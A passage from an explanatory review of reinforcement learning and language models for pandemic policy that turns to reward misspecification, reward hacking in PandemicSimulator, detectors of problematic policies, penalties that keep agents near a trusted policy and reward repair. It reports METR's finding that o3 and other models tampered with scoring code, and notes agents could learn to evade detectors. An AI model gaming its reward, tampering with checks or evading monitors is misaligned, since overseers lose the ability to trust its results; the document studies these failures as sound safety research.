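Mai and colleagues trained agents with PPO and SAC and compared them with two hand-written plans. The "Lax" plan requires masks all year, vaccinates 70% of people in 12 months and closes nothing. The "Aggressive" plan has 80% mask use and vaccinates 85% of people in nine months. Where closures are available, it also closes all schools and workplaces for 120 days and then keeps them half closed. The table gives the cost of one year in millions of dollars. The PPO and SAC figures are the best results reached during training, averaged over four runs, which somewhat favors both methods.

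| Environment | Lax | Aggressive | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR, masks and vaccines | 104 | 136 | 45 | 43 |
| SIR, with closures added | 104 | 1,576 | 92 | 43 |
| SIRV, masks and vaccines | 122 | 166 | 109 | 83 |
| SIRV, with closures added | 116 | 1,577 | 200 | 81 |
| C15, masks and vaccines | 168 | 140 | 74 | 46 |
| C15, with closures added | 167 | 743 | 177 | 46 |

PPO did best in every environment, and its costs hardly changed when closures became available, because it learned not to use them. SAC did much worse with the extra options, and in two environments its costs were higher than the Lax plan's. Closures are so expensive in this benchmark that keeping schools and workplaces about 4% closed all year would account for SAC's extra cost in the SIRV model. SAC's training objective rewards some randomness, which may have made such small, wasteful closures hard to avoid.

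Another explanation Mai and colleagues give is that they tuned SAC only on the simplest environment. After the standard version of PPO in a popular software library failed to learn, they used settings recommended by other researchers. The comparison therefore shows that PPO needed less adjustment, but it does not show that SAC could never match it. PPO also trained faster, taking about three hours per run in the largest environment, compared with 18 for SAC.

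The PPO plan for the SIRV model with closures is to require masks and vaccinate as fast as possible for about 150 days, then stop. Much of its advantage over the Lax plan comes from stopping. Masks for two million people cost about $36 million for a year but $15 million for 150 days, and this saving is about 60% of the difference in total cost between the two plans. A planner could have found most of this saving without a learning agent by trying a few different end dates for the mask rule.

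Neither hand-written plan responds to the number of infections. Because the disease models have no randomness and every run starts with 100 infectious people, the best policy is again equivalent to a fixed calendar, and a responsive rule might not have helped much. The benchmark is therefore a good test of how well an algorithm searches through many possible plans, but it shows little about how the algorithm would handle an epidemic that departs from the forecast.

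### Replaying the epidemic in England

Iannucci and colleagues compare a learning agent, a threshold rule and what the government did. They replay 300 days of the COVID-19 epidemic in England, beginning in August 2020. Every ten days, a controller chooses one of four levels: no restrictions, mild closures such as limits on group size, a partial lockdown with people working from home, or a full lockdown. Its only observation is the daily number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care.

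The controller starts with uncertain estimates of how much each level reduces transmission, based on data from March to August 2020. It keeps 500 sets of possible transmission rates and simulates epidemics with each. When a new intensive-care figure arrives, it gives more weight to the sets that predicted the figure well and gradually replaces those that predicted it badly. At each review, it draws 25 of the current sets and simulates the next 100 days with each, so that its plan allows for uncertainty about the disease.

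The threshold rule has three thresholds for the number of patients in intensive care, and crossing each one leads to the next level of restrictions. The program tries many combinations of thresholds in the simulations and uses the best until the next review. The Q-learning agent divides the number of patients into 200 ranges and learns a value for each restriction level in each range. It does this separately for each of the 25 sets, averages the values and picks the level with the highest average. Both methods choose a restriction level from the same number, but with the Q-learning agent the level need not follow a regular pattern as that number rises.

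Both methods are designed to maximise the same daily reward, −y − κC, where y is the number of patients in intensive care, C is the cost of the restrictions and κ is a weight. C is 0 for no restrictions, 50·log(1 + ℓ) for mild closures, 200ℓ for a partial lockdown and 800ℓ for a full one, where ℓ is the number of consecutive days at the current level or a stricter one. A large penalty applies if y exceeds intensive care capacity.

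At κ = 0.2, the two methods earned nearly the same total reward. Both led to fewer patients in intensive care and a higher reward than the government's actual policy. At κ = 0.5 and 0.8, Q-learning earned more reward than the threshold rule, and its results varied less over ten repetitions. As κ rose, both methods used strict measures less often and allowed more patients to end up in intensive care.

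Q-learning's advantage at the higher weights may come from how the researchers searched for thresholds. To save computing time, they searched the full range of limits only at the first decision and afterwards looked only near the previous choice. A poor first choice could therefore affect the rest of the run, which Iannucci and colleagues give as the likely reason for the threshold rule's more variable results. Both methods had the same computing time, so the experiment supports Q-learning as the faster way to find a good rule, but it does not show that the best threshold rule is worse. A full search at every decision might have reduced or eliminated the gap.

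The team also tried ordinary Q-learning, which learns only from the consequences of its actual decisions. It reacted late and weakly, and intensive care became fuller than it had been in reality. The agent had to learn 800 values from only 30 decisions. A health authority could not train an agent by trial and error during an epidemic, so nearly all of the agent's experience would have to come from a simulator.

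### Why a replay is not a trial

In a trial, researchers would observe the results of each policy, but England had only one epidemic, so nobody observed how many patients there would have been under other restrictions. Iannucci and colleagues therefore generated the alternative history with their model, fitted to the complete series of intensive-care data. The controllers plan with the same equations. They have to estimate the transmission rates, but they never face an epidemic that works differently from their simulations, whereas a real authority almost certainly would.

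To check the model, the researchers ran it with the government's actual restrictions, and it closely reproduced the observed intensive-care numbers, but they had fitted it to those same numbers. The match shows that the model can describe what happened, but the comparison with the government depends on its predictions for restrictions that England did not impose. Each level of restriction also has a constant effect on transmission throughout the replay, so the model leaves out new variants and people growing tired of the rules.

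The controllers also relied on some information from later in the epidemic. Iannucci and colleagues used data up to December 2020, several months into the replay, to help fix two of the model's rates: how quickly people become infectious and how quickly they recover. A government making decisions in August could not have known those rates.

A more basic doubt comes from one published setting, in which the model's daily probabilities imply that about half of unvaccinated infectious people enter intensive care, far above the true share for COVID-19. If this is not a misprint, the model can match the patient numbers only by having far too few infections, so hardly anyone would become immune by catching the disease. In the analysis by Morris and colleagues, the timing of restrictions is so important because people gain immunity this way.

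The comparison also judges the government by a score it never tried to maximise. Under this score, a continuous 30-day lockdown carries a penalty of 372,000 points before weighting, while three separate ten-day lockdowns carry a total penalty of 132,000. A controller trained to maximise the score will therefore break up its lockdowns. A government has to consider whether people would understand and follow such a pattern, and it may also care about deaths, schools or keeping its promises. Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their results benefit from the choice of reward. They add that their controllers can jump from any level to any other, whereas real authorities might want smoother changes.

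The paper describes its practical lesson as acting slightly earlier and lifting strict measures somewhat earlier, and it says this is not meant as a criticism of decisions made at the time. Acting earlier fits the theoretical results on late restrictions. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and it would be hard to reproduce exactly because the paper gives intensive care capacity as 6,000 patients in one place and 5,000 in another, with penalties that differ by a factor of ten.

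### Language models as policymakers

Some recent experiments replace the trained policy with a large language model, which takes a description of the situation and outputs a decision. The model needs no training on simulated epidemics and can produce an explanation in ordinary language, although the explanation may not reflect how it reached the decision.

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) ask GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to play the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week, it receives the recent number of cases, last week's restrictions and five records from earlier weeks, with recent ones more likely to appear. It forecasts next week's cases and sets a level of business restrictions, G, between 0 and 1. An SEIR model multiplies transmission by 1 − 0.8G and by a random factor that changes daily. The prompt describes the mayor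 as valuing both public health and the economy and preferring to keep the city open.

The researchers ran each version ten times for a simulated year. The basic mayor tightened restrictions when cases rose and relaxed them when cases fell. Adding a paragraph on how epidemics grow and how restrictions slow them made the mayor act earlier and more strictly, and reduced cases by about a third. Compared with the basic mayor, averaging ten separate answers increased cases by about a third without this paragraph and reduced them by about half with it. All four set-ups had fewer cases in a second version of the simulation, where people also became more careful as cases rose.

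Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that averaging failed because one bad answer, such as lifting all restrictions, can distort the result. This is at most part of the explanation, because one answer out of ten can change the average by no more than 0.1.

They conclude that the extra paragraph improved the quality of decisions. They measure success by the number of cases, the accuracy of the forecasts and the reduction in transmission. None of these measures includes the economic cost that the mayor is supposed to consider, so a stricter mayor will score better. R0 is 2 here, and any constant restriction above 0.625 makes the outbreak shrink on average. A rule that set G to 0.7 from the first decision onwards would keep cases very low without a language model, and a complete shutdown would do even better. The experiment shows that a short text can change how a language model responds to an epidemic,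 but not that the model balances health and the economy well.

*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) applies language models to the coordination problem that Libin and colleagues studied with school closures. Each region has its own language model, which fits a disease model to local infection and travel data and uses it to simulate the near future. The language models then exchange messages and agree on measures such as screening arrivals, reducing travel from certain regions or spreading travel out over time.

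*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model that proposes measures with a neural network that predicts their effects. The network learns from past data how infections, hospital admissions and deaths develop in connected regions under different restrictions. Before each decision, fixed public health protocols rule out some measures, such as vaccinating groups in the wrong order, and the program uses standard formulas to estimate how fast the disease is spreading and how severe it is. The language model then proposes a plan with reasons, and the network simulates the result. The program stores lessons from these simulations and uses them to adjust the formulas in later, similar situations.

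Memon and colleagues tested the system on historical COVID-19 and influenza data. They report up to 59% fewer hospital admissions, and about 16% fewer on average across six language models. The system also did better than policies from reinforcement learning and from optimal control, a mathematical method for planning with a known model.

These reductions are predictions, because no region followed the proposed plans. Predicting the effect of a restriction from past data is difficult, since governments tend to impose strict measures when hospitals are already filling up. A network trained on such data may associate lockdowns with bad outcomes or misjudge how much they help. Memon and colleagues recognise that earlier restrictions partly affected the course of past epidemics, and their network predicted the size of epidemic peaks better than other forecasting methods. But it could still be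 wrong about measures that governments did not choose. A program that searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome will also tend to select plans whose benefits the network overestimates.

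## Experiments in which the agent is given an incomplete goal

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained and judged each agent by a score they considered adequate. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately trained agents on a proxy reward they considered wrong, then evaluated them with a true reward not used in training. They wanted to know how the true reward changes as agents become more capable. One of their four test environments was PandemicSimulator, the simulated town with five stages of restriction. There, with one of two proxies, the true reward fell sharply once the agent's neural network was large enough.

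### Two proxies for the same goal

The true reward in the pandemic task penalizes harm to health, harm to the economy, and political damage from restrictions. One proxy reward includes all three but gives too little weight to health, and the other leaves out political damage. Pan and colleagues trained policy networks of different sizes on each proxy and compared the results.

Underweighting health caused no misalignment. Agents with larger neural networks did not do worse on the true reward than agents with smaller ones, even though they were maximising the wrong reward. A wrong weight does harm only if it changes which policy scores highest. A full hospital may still carry the largest penalty when health is underweighted, and an agent penalised for long restrictions also scores better by stopping an outbreak early.

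Leaving out political cost, by contrast, did little damage until the agent's network reached a certain size, beyond which the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, a level of capability at which the agent's behaviour changes in kind and the true reward falls abruptly. It worries them because someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of the problem.

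### Three kinds of reward error

Pan and colleagues sort reward errors into three types. In one, *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights, such as counting a day in intensive care for half of what it should.

A proxy has an *ontological* error when it uses a different measure for the same concept. For example, a health ministry might count positive tests because it cannot count infections. An agent that also controlled the number of tests could improve its score by testing fewer people, without slowing the spread of the disease.

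In a *scope* error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. If the score counts only patients in the capital's hospitals, an agent with limited resources has no reason to use any of them elsewhere. If it counts only the first four months, the agent may postpone a large outbreak to the fifth. Pan and colleagues tested this error in a traffic simulation but not in the pandemic one.

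The missing political cost is classified as an ontological error, although it would fit the definition of misweighting equally well, with a weight of zero. The two pandemic proxies don't show that ontological errors are more dangerous than misweighting, because they differ both in which cost they change and in whether they reduce or remove it. One reduces the weight of health, and the other removes the political cost. An experiment that lowered the political weight in steps, from its full value to zero, would separate the effects of these two differences.

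Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies across the four environments. With five of them, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden. The researchers chose the proxies themselves, so these figures don't estimate how often reward errors cause trouble in general.

### What the larger network did

The larger network imposed restrictions before signs of illness were visible. As a result, few people needed intensive care, and average restrictions over the whole run were low. The policy did well on health and the economy, the two objectives it had been trained on.

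This result is expected from the theory of epidemic control. Morris and colleagues showed how much less effective a restriction is if it starts a week late. In a town of 1,000 people, a short early restriction can end an outbreak that would otherwise require a long one. But to restrict early, an agent has to recognise an outbreak from a few positive tests, while the hospital is still empty. A small network may be able to learn only a simpler rule, such as tightening restrictions when many people are ill. If so, the smaller networks avoided the political cost because they were not good enough at controlling epidemics to incur it.

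Early restrictions are politically difficult because people are asked to accept them before they can see the threat. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a true reward for pandemic control in ordinary language. The agent should avoid large numbers of critical patients, severe lockdowns, frequent changes of stage and "unjustified tightening", which means raising restrictions while infections are low. The paper includes this last item because restrictions feel more burdensome to people who see no immediate danger. A reward of this kind would penalize the larger network's main strength.

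Pan and colleagues also varied the share of the population tested at random, which changed how much the agent could see. More testing slightly lowered the true reward and had no clear effect on the proxy reward. The true reward may have fallen because better information allowed the agent to act even earlier. But if the agent had used the extra tests to get better at its assigned task, the proxy reward should have risen too, so the result is weak evidence for this explanation. It does show that better data about the epidemic doesn't fix an incomplete goal.

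### Why a correlated proxy can still fail

Pan and colleagues found that a proxy reward can be positively correlated with the true reward even while hacking occurs, so a designer cannot reliably check a proxy by comparing the two rewards on past behaviour.

Suppose a government restricts people only when the public can see that many are ill, so its political cost is always 1 point a week. Over four weeks, its other costs are 0, 2, 4 and 6 points. The proxy reward leaves out political cost, so it is always one point higher than the true reward, and the two are perfectly correlated. An agent trained on the proxy also restricts people in weeks with little visible illness. This lowers the other costs to 1 point a week but raises the political cost to 6. The agent's average proxy reward is −1, better than the government's −3, but its average true reward is −7, worse than the government's −4. Nobody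 could have found the problem in the government's record, because it contained no week with strict restrictions and little visible illness.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a base policy, such as an imitation of past government measures, and calculate

r = E[ (R̃ − J̃)/σ̃ · (R − J)/σ ],

where R̃ and R are the proxy and true rewards for a situation and the action taken in it, J̃ and J are their averages under the base policy, and σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations. The average E covers the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. A reward is a reasonable proxy if r is above zero. Hacking occurs if an agent that optimises such a proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy.

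The definition excludes two cases that people might otherwise call hacking. In the first, a designer trains an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward. The result is terrible, but the score was never a proxy for the goal. In the second, the agent does better than the base policy but falls short of the best possible result, so the proxy has still been useful. This second exclusion matters for the pandemic experiment because a large network that does much worse than a small one might still do better than past governments, in which case it has not hacked its reward in this sense.

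In PandemicSimulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a proxy reward that omits political cost was positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The correlation no longer held when they trained an agent on the proxy. Their table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy, imitating government and hand-written strategies | −12.26 |
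| Trained on the proxy | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy, stopped at its best point | −9.18 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 |

The third row shows that training on the proxy can improve the true reward at first but make it worse if it continues for too long. The point at which the true reward peaked varied considerably between runs, and a designer without access to the true reward would not know when training had reached it.

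### Was the early policy a mistake?

One objection to the result is that the larger network learned a good policy, which the experimenters were wrong to mark down. The policy prevented serious illness with restrictions that were light on average, which is close to what a public health authority hopes to achieve.

The reward that Kompella and colleagues originally used in PandemicSimulator has no term for public resentment, which gives this objection some support. The policy that Pan and colleagues call misaligned could be excellent when judged by that reward.

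The objection is stronger if the proxy and true rewards differ only in the political term. Any policy that scores higher on the proxy must then do better on health, the economy and any other shared terms taken together. A fall in the true reward can therefore come only from the political term. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward fell from −12.26 to −29.57, and political cost would have risen by somewhat more than that drop. Someone who rejects the experimenters' view of political cost can therefore also reject the finding of harm.

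Whether the agent's behavior counts as reward hacking depends on how much weight political cost should get. Suppose an early plan causes 2 points of harm to health, 2 to the economy and 5 of political cost, while a late plan causes 6, 3 and 1. Without the political term, the early plan is better, at 4 points against 9. If w is the weight on political cost, the totals become 4 + 5w and 9 + w, so the early plan remains better as long as w is below 1.25. An agent that chooses the early plan because the proxy favors it is therefore right if the weight should be 1, but the same choice is reward hacking if the weight should be 2. Pan and colleagues' paper does not print the weights in its pandemic rewards, so a reader cannot tell how much smaller the political weight would have to be for the sharp fall to disappear.

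The reply to the objection is that ignoring public consent does harm. People who are told to stay at home when nobody they know is ill may feel that the government is abusing its power, and they may be right to want a say even if the restriction would protect them. They may also stop following the rules, or refuse to follow the next set when the danger is greater, so a policy that looks good for one outbreak could leave the authority less able to control another.

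PandemicSimulator cannot test the practical half of this reply because the chance that a person ignores the rules is fixed, regardless of how the government has behaved. Resentment has no effect on the spread of the disease, so it affects only the true reward, through a term the experimenters added. If compliance fell after an unexplained restriction, infections would rise and the agent might learn to avoid such restrictions even without a political term in its reward, but that reward would still place no value on consent itself.

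A score that treats every tightening at low infection levels as unjustified will penalise a lockdown that stops an epidemic as well as a pointless one, because a successful early restriction prevents the illness that would have convinced people it was necessary. The true reward may thus contain an ontological error of its own, since it depends on whether the public can see a threat, when it should depend on whether a threat exists and whether people would accept the restriction if someone explained it to them.

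A policy in the simulator could achieve both good health and public consent. The agent that Laidlaw and colleagues trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65, far above both the base policy and the agent trained on the proxy. Some policies therefore did well on everything the true reward counts, but the agent trained on the proxy had no incentive to look for them. This is the best argument for treating the omission as a mistake, because even a small political weight might have led the agent to choose a less intrusive policy among several that controlled the disease about equally well.

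Other researchers have tried to avoid fixing a single balance between outcomes. Iannucci and colleagues, who replayed the English epidemic, discussed their reward with experts but expect policymakers to adjust it, since losses to society and people's preferences are hard to quantify. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) trains one network that takes the desired balance as an input, so a user can ask for a policy that favours health or one that favours the economy. The network sets closures, vaccination and quarantine each at a level from 0 to 10, which gives 1,331 combinations. Making the balance an input shows where people disagree about the weights and lets officials settle the disagreement after training. It would not help with a consideration that nobody had thought to include, and the paper's measure of economic cost is not calibrated to real costs.

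### How later papers describe the same failure

Later papers have reused the pandemic task as a standard test, but they don't all describe the same behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, report that the agent trained on the proxy "maintains a high lockdown level even when infection rates are low". If this is true for most of a run, the behaviour is hard to defend as good public health and hard to reconcile with the account by Pan and colleagues, in which the agent keeps restrictions low on average.

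Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state that they use the same pandemic environment and configuration as the two earlier papers. In all three, the proxy reward omits political cost, but the training differed. Pan and colleagues compared neural networks of several sizes, while Laidlaw and colleagues used only one, with two layers of 128 units, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adopted the same design. Both later teams also started the agent from the base policy, so it imitated past government measures before it received any proxy reward.

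Laidlaw and colleagues trained for 260 rounds of 3,860 steps, or about a million in total. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cut the training to 100 rounds of 3,840 steps, or 384,000 in total, to save computing time. One run of the simulation lasts 192 steps, so their agent learned from about 2,000 epidemics instead of about 5,200. They checked that training on the proxy still led to reward hacking.

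These differences could explain the two descriptions. The base policy imitates strategies that include a long period at the strictest stage. An agent that starts from this policy may learn that strict restrictions prevent illness but never learn how early it can lift them, especially if training is short. The high lockdown level would then be partly due to incomplete training, whereas the larger network in the original experiment had learned to restrict people early and briefly.

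The rewards may also have changed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which uses the same simulator, describes the true reward as a balance of infection severity, political disruption and smooth changes of policy, and does not mention the economy separately. If most of the penalty for restrictions were in the political term, removing that term would leave almost no penalty for lockdowns, and an agent would have little reason to end them. If the economic penalty were large, a permanent lockdown would lower the proxy reward, and a capable agent would avoid it. The papers' appendices show that the training changed but not whether the rewards did, because the papers describe the rewards without listing the weights.

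Until someone compares the reward settings and runs both kinds of agent side by side, it is safest to treat these as two different failures with the same cause. The objection that the agent's behavior is good public health applies much more to the early, light restrictions than to the lasting lockdown, which burdens people long after the benefit has gone.

### What a few networks in one simulator can show

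The original experiment is a counterexample to the assumption that a proxy which works for a weak agent will also work for a stronger one. The larger network did worse on the true reward because it was better at optimizing the proxy it had been given.

The experiment provides much less evidence about where such a threshold lies. It tested only a few neural network sizes, so a steep but gradual decline can look like a sudden drop. The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure of capability, because a larger network may need different training settings and a small one might discover the same early restrictions if trained for longer. To establish a threshold, researchers would have to train many networks of intermediate sizes several times each and report the restrictions, hospital use and political cost separately. They could then see whether the agents' behaviour changed abruptly or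 only their score did.

The later experiments cannot fill this gap because they use a single network size. They also provide little evidence of how common hacking is. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training settings to ensure that hacking would occur without countermeasures, which is sensible for a study of countermeasures but rules out estimating how often hacking occurs. Whether hacking occurs can also depend on the agent's starting policy. In a small grid world where the agent waters tomatoes, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw no hacking when the agent started from the reference policy, so they started it from random weights instead.

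METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and other leading large language models had sometimes raised their scores on programming tasks by tampering with the scoring code or exploiting errors in it. These models are far more capable than the pandemic agents, so reward hacking is not confined to small networks in simple simulators. But METR's examples involve obvious cheating that hardly anyone would defend, so they don't help in judging cases like the early lockdown, where people can agree on everything the agent did and still disagree about whether it did anything wrong.

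## Experiments on detecting and correcting an incomplete goal

Whether or not the early lockdown was a mistake, a health authority would want to notice when an agent starts to act in unexpected ways. Researchers have used PandemicSimulator to test methods for detecting such a change, limiting it, and correcting the reward that causes it. The designers in these experiments have only an incomplete proxy reward, not the true reward, so they need another source of information about what people want. Most of the methods use a base policy whose results people accept.

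### Comparing an agent's actions with a trusted policy's

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the paper that found the sharp fall in true reward, also contains a test for detectors of problematic policies. Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxy that omits political cost. One author labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the others. After the team dropped ambiguous cases, 13 policies remained, 6 of them problematic. A detector receives an unlabelled policy and a base policy that people have checked, here a small network with two layers of 16 units, and must score how suspicious the unlabelled policy is.

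The detectors measure how differently the two policies would act. The unlabelled policy controls the town in 32 simulated outbreaks of 200 steps each. At every step, the program records the probabilities with which this policy would raise, lower or keep the current restrictions, and computes the base policy's probabilities for the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance,

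½ Σ (√p − √q)²,

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for an action and the sum runs over the three actions. The distance is 0 if the policies agree completely and 1 if they never choose the same action. If one policy tightens restrictions with probability 90% and keeps them with probability 10%, and the other does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which uses logarithms, measures the same kind of difference.

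A detector then has to turn 200 distances into one score. Suppose policy A differs from the base policy by 0.4 at ten steps and not at all otherwise, while policy B differs by 0.05 at every step. The mean distance is 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B, so a detector that uses the mean rates B as more suspicious. Using the range, the largest distance minus the smallest, reverses the ranking, because the range is 0.4 for A and 0 for B.

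Pan and colleagues judge detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random scores give 50% on average. The pandemic experiment has 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, so its AUROC is the share of the 42 possible pairs that a detector orders correctly.

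| Detector | Pandemic: pairs in the right order | Pandemic: AUROC | Four traffic tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jensen–Shannon divergence | 19 of 42 | 45% | 53% to 89% |
| Mean Hellinger distance | 25 of 42 | 60% | 55% to 89% |
| Range of Hellinger distance | 37 of 42 | 88% | 57% to 76% |

The range detector may do well in the pandemic task because an early lockdown departs only briefly from the base policy. The lockdown produces a few large distances at the start of an outbreak, and averaging over the whole run dilutes them. In a traffic task where the proxy measured speed on only part of the road, the range detector reached 57% and both mean detectors reached 75%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. To choose the right detector, an authority would have to know in advance how its agent would go wrong, or test the detectors on labelled policies, which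 requires the true reward.

A distance also shows only that a policy is different, not that it is worse, so an agent that found a much better way to control an epidemic would look suspicious too. The published scores imply that the range detector, at its best threshold, flagged all six problematic policies and one acceptable policy, which had the second-highest score of all 13. With so few policies, the percentages are also sensitive to individual results. If one problematic policy dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC would fall by 17 points.

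Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could eventually use a detector during training to discourage unwanted behaviour. They warn that the agent would then be learning to evade the detector as well as to control the epidemic. It could, for example, spread a departure evenly over the whole run to evade the range detector.

### Keeping the agent close to the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues build the comparison into training by having their agent maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty for behaving unlike the base policy. Developers of large language models commonly use a penalty of this kind that compares the probabilities the two policies assign to actions. In an epidemic, however, small differences in daily decisions add up. A policy that is slightly slower to tighten restrictions each day may let an outbreak grow larger than it ever does under the base policy.

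Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations the policies get into. The *occupancy measure* of a policy π is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(s_t = s, a_t = a) ],

where the indicator 1(…) is 1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise. It is the share of time, discounted by γ, that the policy spends taking that action in that state. A policy's average reward depends only on these shares. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same true reward, even if nobody knows what the true reward is.

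The paper compares two occupancy measures using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of μ_π/μ_base − 1 under the new policy. Suppose the new policy spends all its time in situations that took up half of the base policy's time, in the same proportions as before. Then μ_π/μ_base is 2 in all of those situations, and χ² is 1. If those situations took up a fifth of the base policy's time, the ratio is 5 and χ² is 4.

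If the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the base policy is r, with r above zero, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the bound is (1 − 0.6·√χ²)/0.8. At χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. The bound falls to zero at a χ² of about 2.8. At χ² = 4 it is −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss.

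A correlation of 1 removes the penalty, but it does not make every departure from the base policy safe. The theorem covers only policies that never do anything the base policy never does, since χ² is infinite for any other policy. It therefore excludes the example of the government that never restricted people before illness was visible, where a perfect correlation did not help.

The program cannot count how often each situation occurs, because an observation in the pandemic task contains 312 numbers. Instead, it trains another neural network to tell the two policies' situations apart and estimates the ratio from that network's output. PPO then trains the agent on the proxy reward minus the resulting penalty.

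Without a penalty, training on the proxy lowered the true reward from the base policy's −12.26 to −29.57. The table gives the corresponding median true rewards for agents trained with a penalty based on either χ² or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL grows more slowly than χ² when a policy enters situations that are rare under the base policy.

| What the penalty compares | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|
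| Probabilities of actions | −12.29 | −12.20 |
| Occupancy of states and actions | −11.17 | −11.73 |
| Occupancy of states only | −10.68 | −10.24 |

All six penalties prevented the harm. Those comparing action probabilities did so only by keeping the agent at about the base policy's level, while those comparing occupancy allowed some improvement. The best result, −10.24, is 2.02 better than the base policy. Training directly on the true reward gave −2.65, which is 9.61 better than the base policy, so the best penalty achieved about a fifth of the possible gain. The theory favours χ² over KL, but the best pandemic result came from KL, by a margin of 0.44, which is smaller than that method's standard deviation between runs.

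Even these modest gains depended on the true reward, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who did not know the true reward could not calculate r and would have to choose the strength from an estimate of it. The agent trained on the proxy alone had scored −9.18 when stopped at its best point, better than every agent in the table, but finding that point also requires the true reward. A practical advantage of the penalty is that making it too strong does little damage, because the agent then stays close to the base policy.

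The improvement is small because the method penalizes the agent for straying far from the situations reached by the base policy, which imitates past strategies. If governments rarely tried the best plan, the penalty keeps the agent away from it. The method therefore suits an authority that is fairly satisfied with past practice and wants to improve on it cautiously.

### Preparing for the worst reward that fits the proxy

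*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* makes the same assumption about correlation but treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward, not as something to maximise. Any reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy could be the true one. For each policy, the method works out which of these rewards would give the worst result, and it trains the agent to make that result as good as possible. In standard deviations, the worst case has an exact formula,

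true gain ≥ r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²),

where G is the proxy gain. With r = 0.8 and G = 1, the guarantee at χ² = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. At χ² = 4 it hardly changes, from −0.25 to −0.24. In the first case, the agent departs from the base policy only to reach situations that the proxy rates highly. In the second, most of the departure has nothing to do with the proxy, and an unfavourable true reward could make it costly. The new formula makes better use of a small departure but cannot make a large one safe.

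For the pandemic task, the researchers trained with an assumed r of 0.7, which they chose by comparing worst-case results instead of true rewards. They also tested a linear version, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as infections and the stage of restrictions. The general version did best when the worst case could be any correlated reward, and the linear version did best when it had to be a weighted sum. Both were competitive with Laidlaw and colleagues' method on the true reward. The worst-case results are unsurprising, since each version was trained for the measure on which it did best.

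A more informative test included political cost among the weighted quantities and used 1,000 random sets of weights at each of several correlations. The general version had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The linear version did best in the pandemic task at correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9.

The linear version's advantage shrank when the worst-case test included quantities missing from the list used in training, while the general version lost little. This weakness matters for incomplete goals because designers who forget political cost when they write the proxy will probably leave it off that list too.

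The paper's proxy reward for the pandemic task has a weight of 10 on infections, 0.1 on keeping the restriction stage low and 0.01 on smooth changes. The true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10. The weights are not directly comparable because the quantities have different scales, but they suggest that most of the penalty for restrictions lies in the political term. If so, the lack of that term in the proxy would help explain the lasting lockdown that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observed.

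Both methods may measure departures from the base policy poorly. The network that compares situations was undertrained in Laidlaw and colleagues' original version, and training it more improved the worst-case results. In the pandemic task, however, it identified none of the agents' situations as outside the base policy's experience. The researchers suspect that it was still not fully trained or could not recognise rare events. If so, the penalty may have missed some of the behaviour it was meant to discourage.

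### Repairing the reward by comparing epidemics

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct the reward instead of holding the agent back. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), defines the new reward as

proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The correction g is a neural network and starts at zero. In each round, the program trains an agent on the current reward and then runs both this agent and the base policy. Someone looks at pairs of simulated epidemics, one from each policy, and says which is preferable. The program learns a new correction from all the answers so far, and the next round begins.

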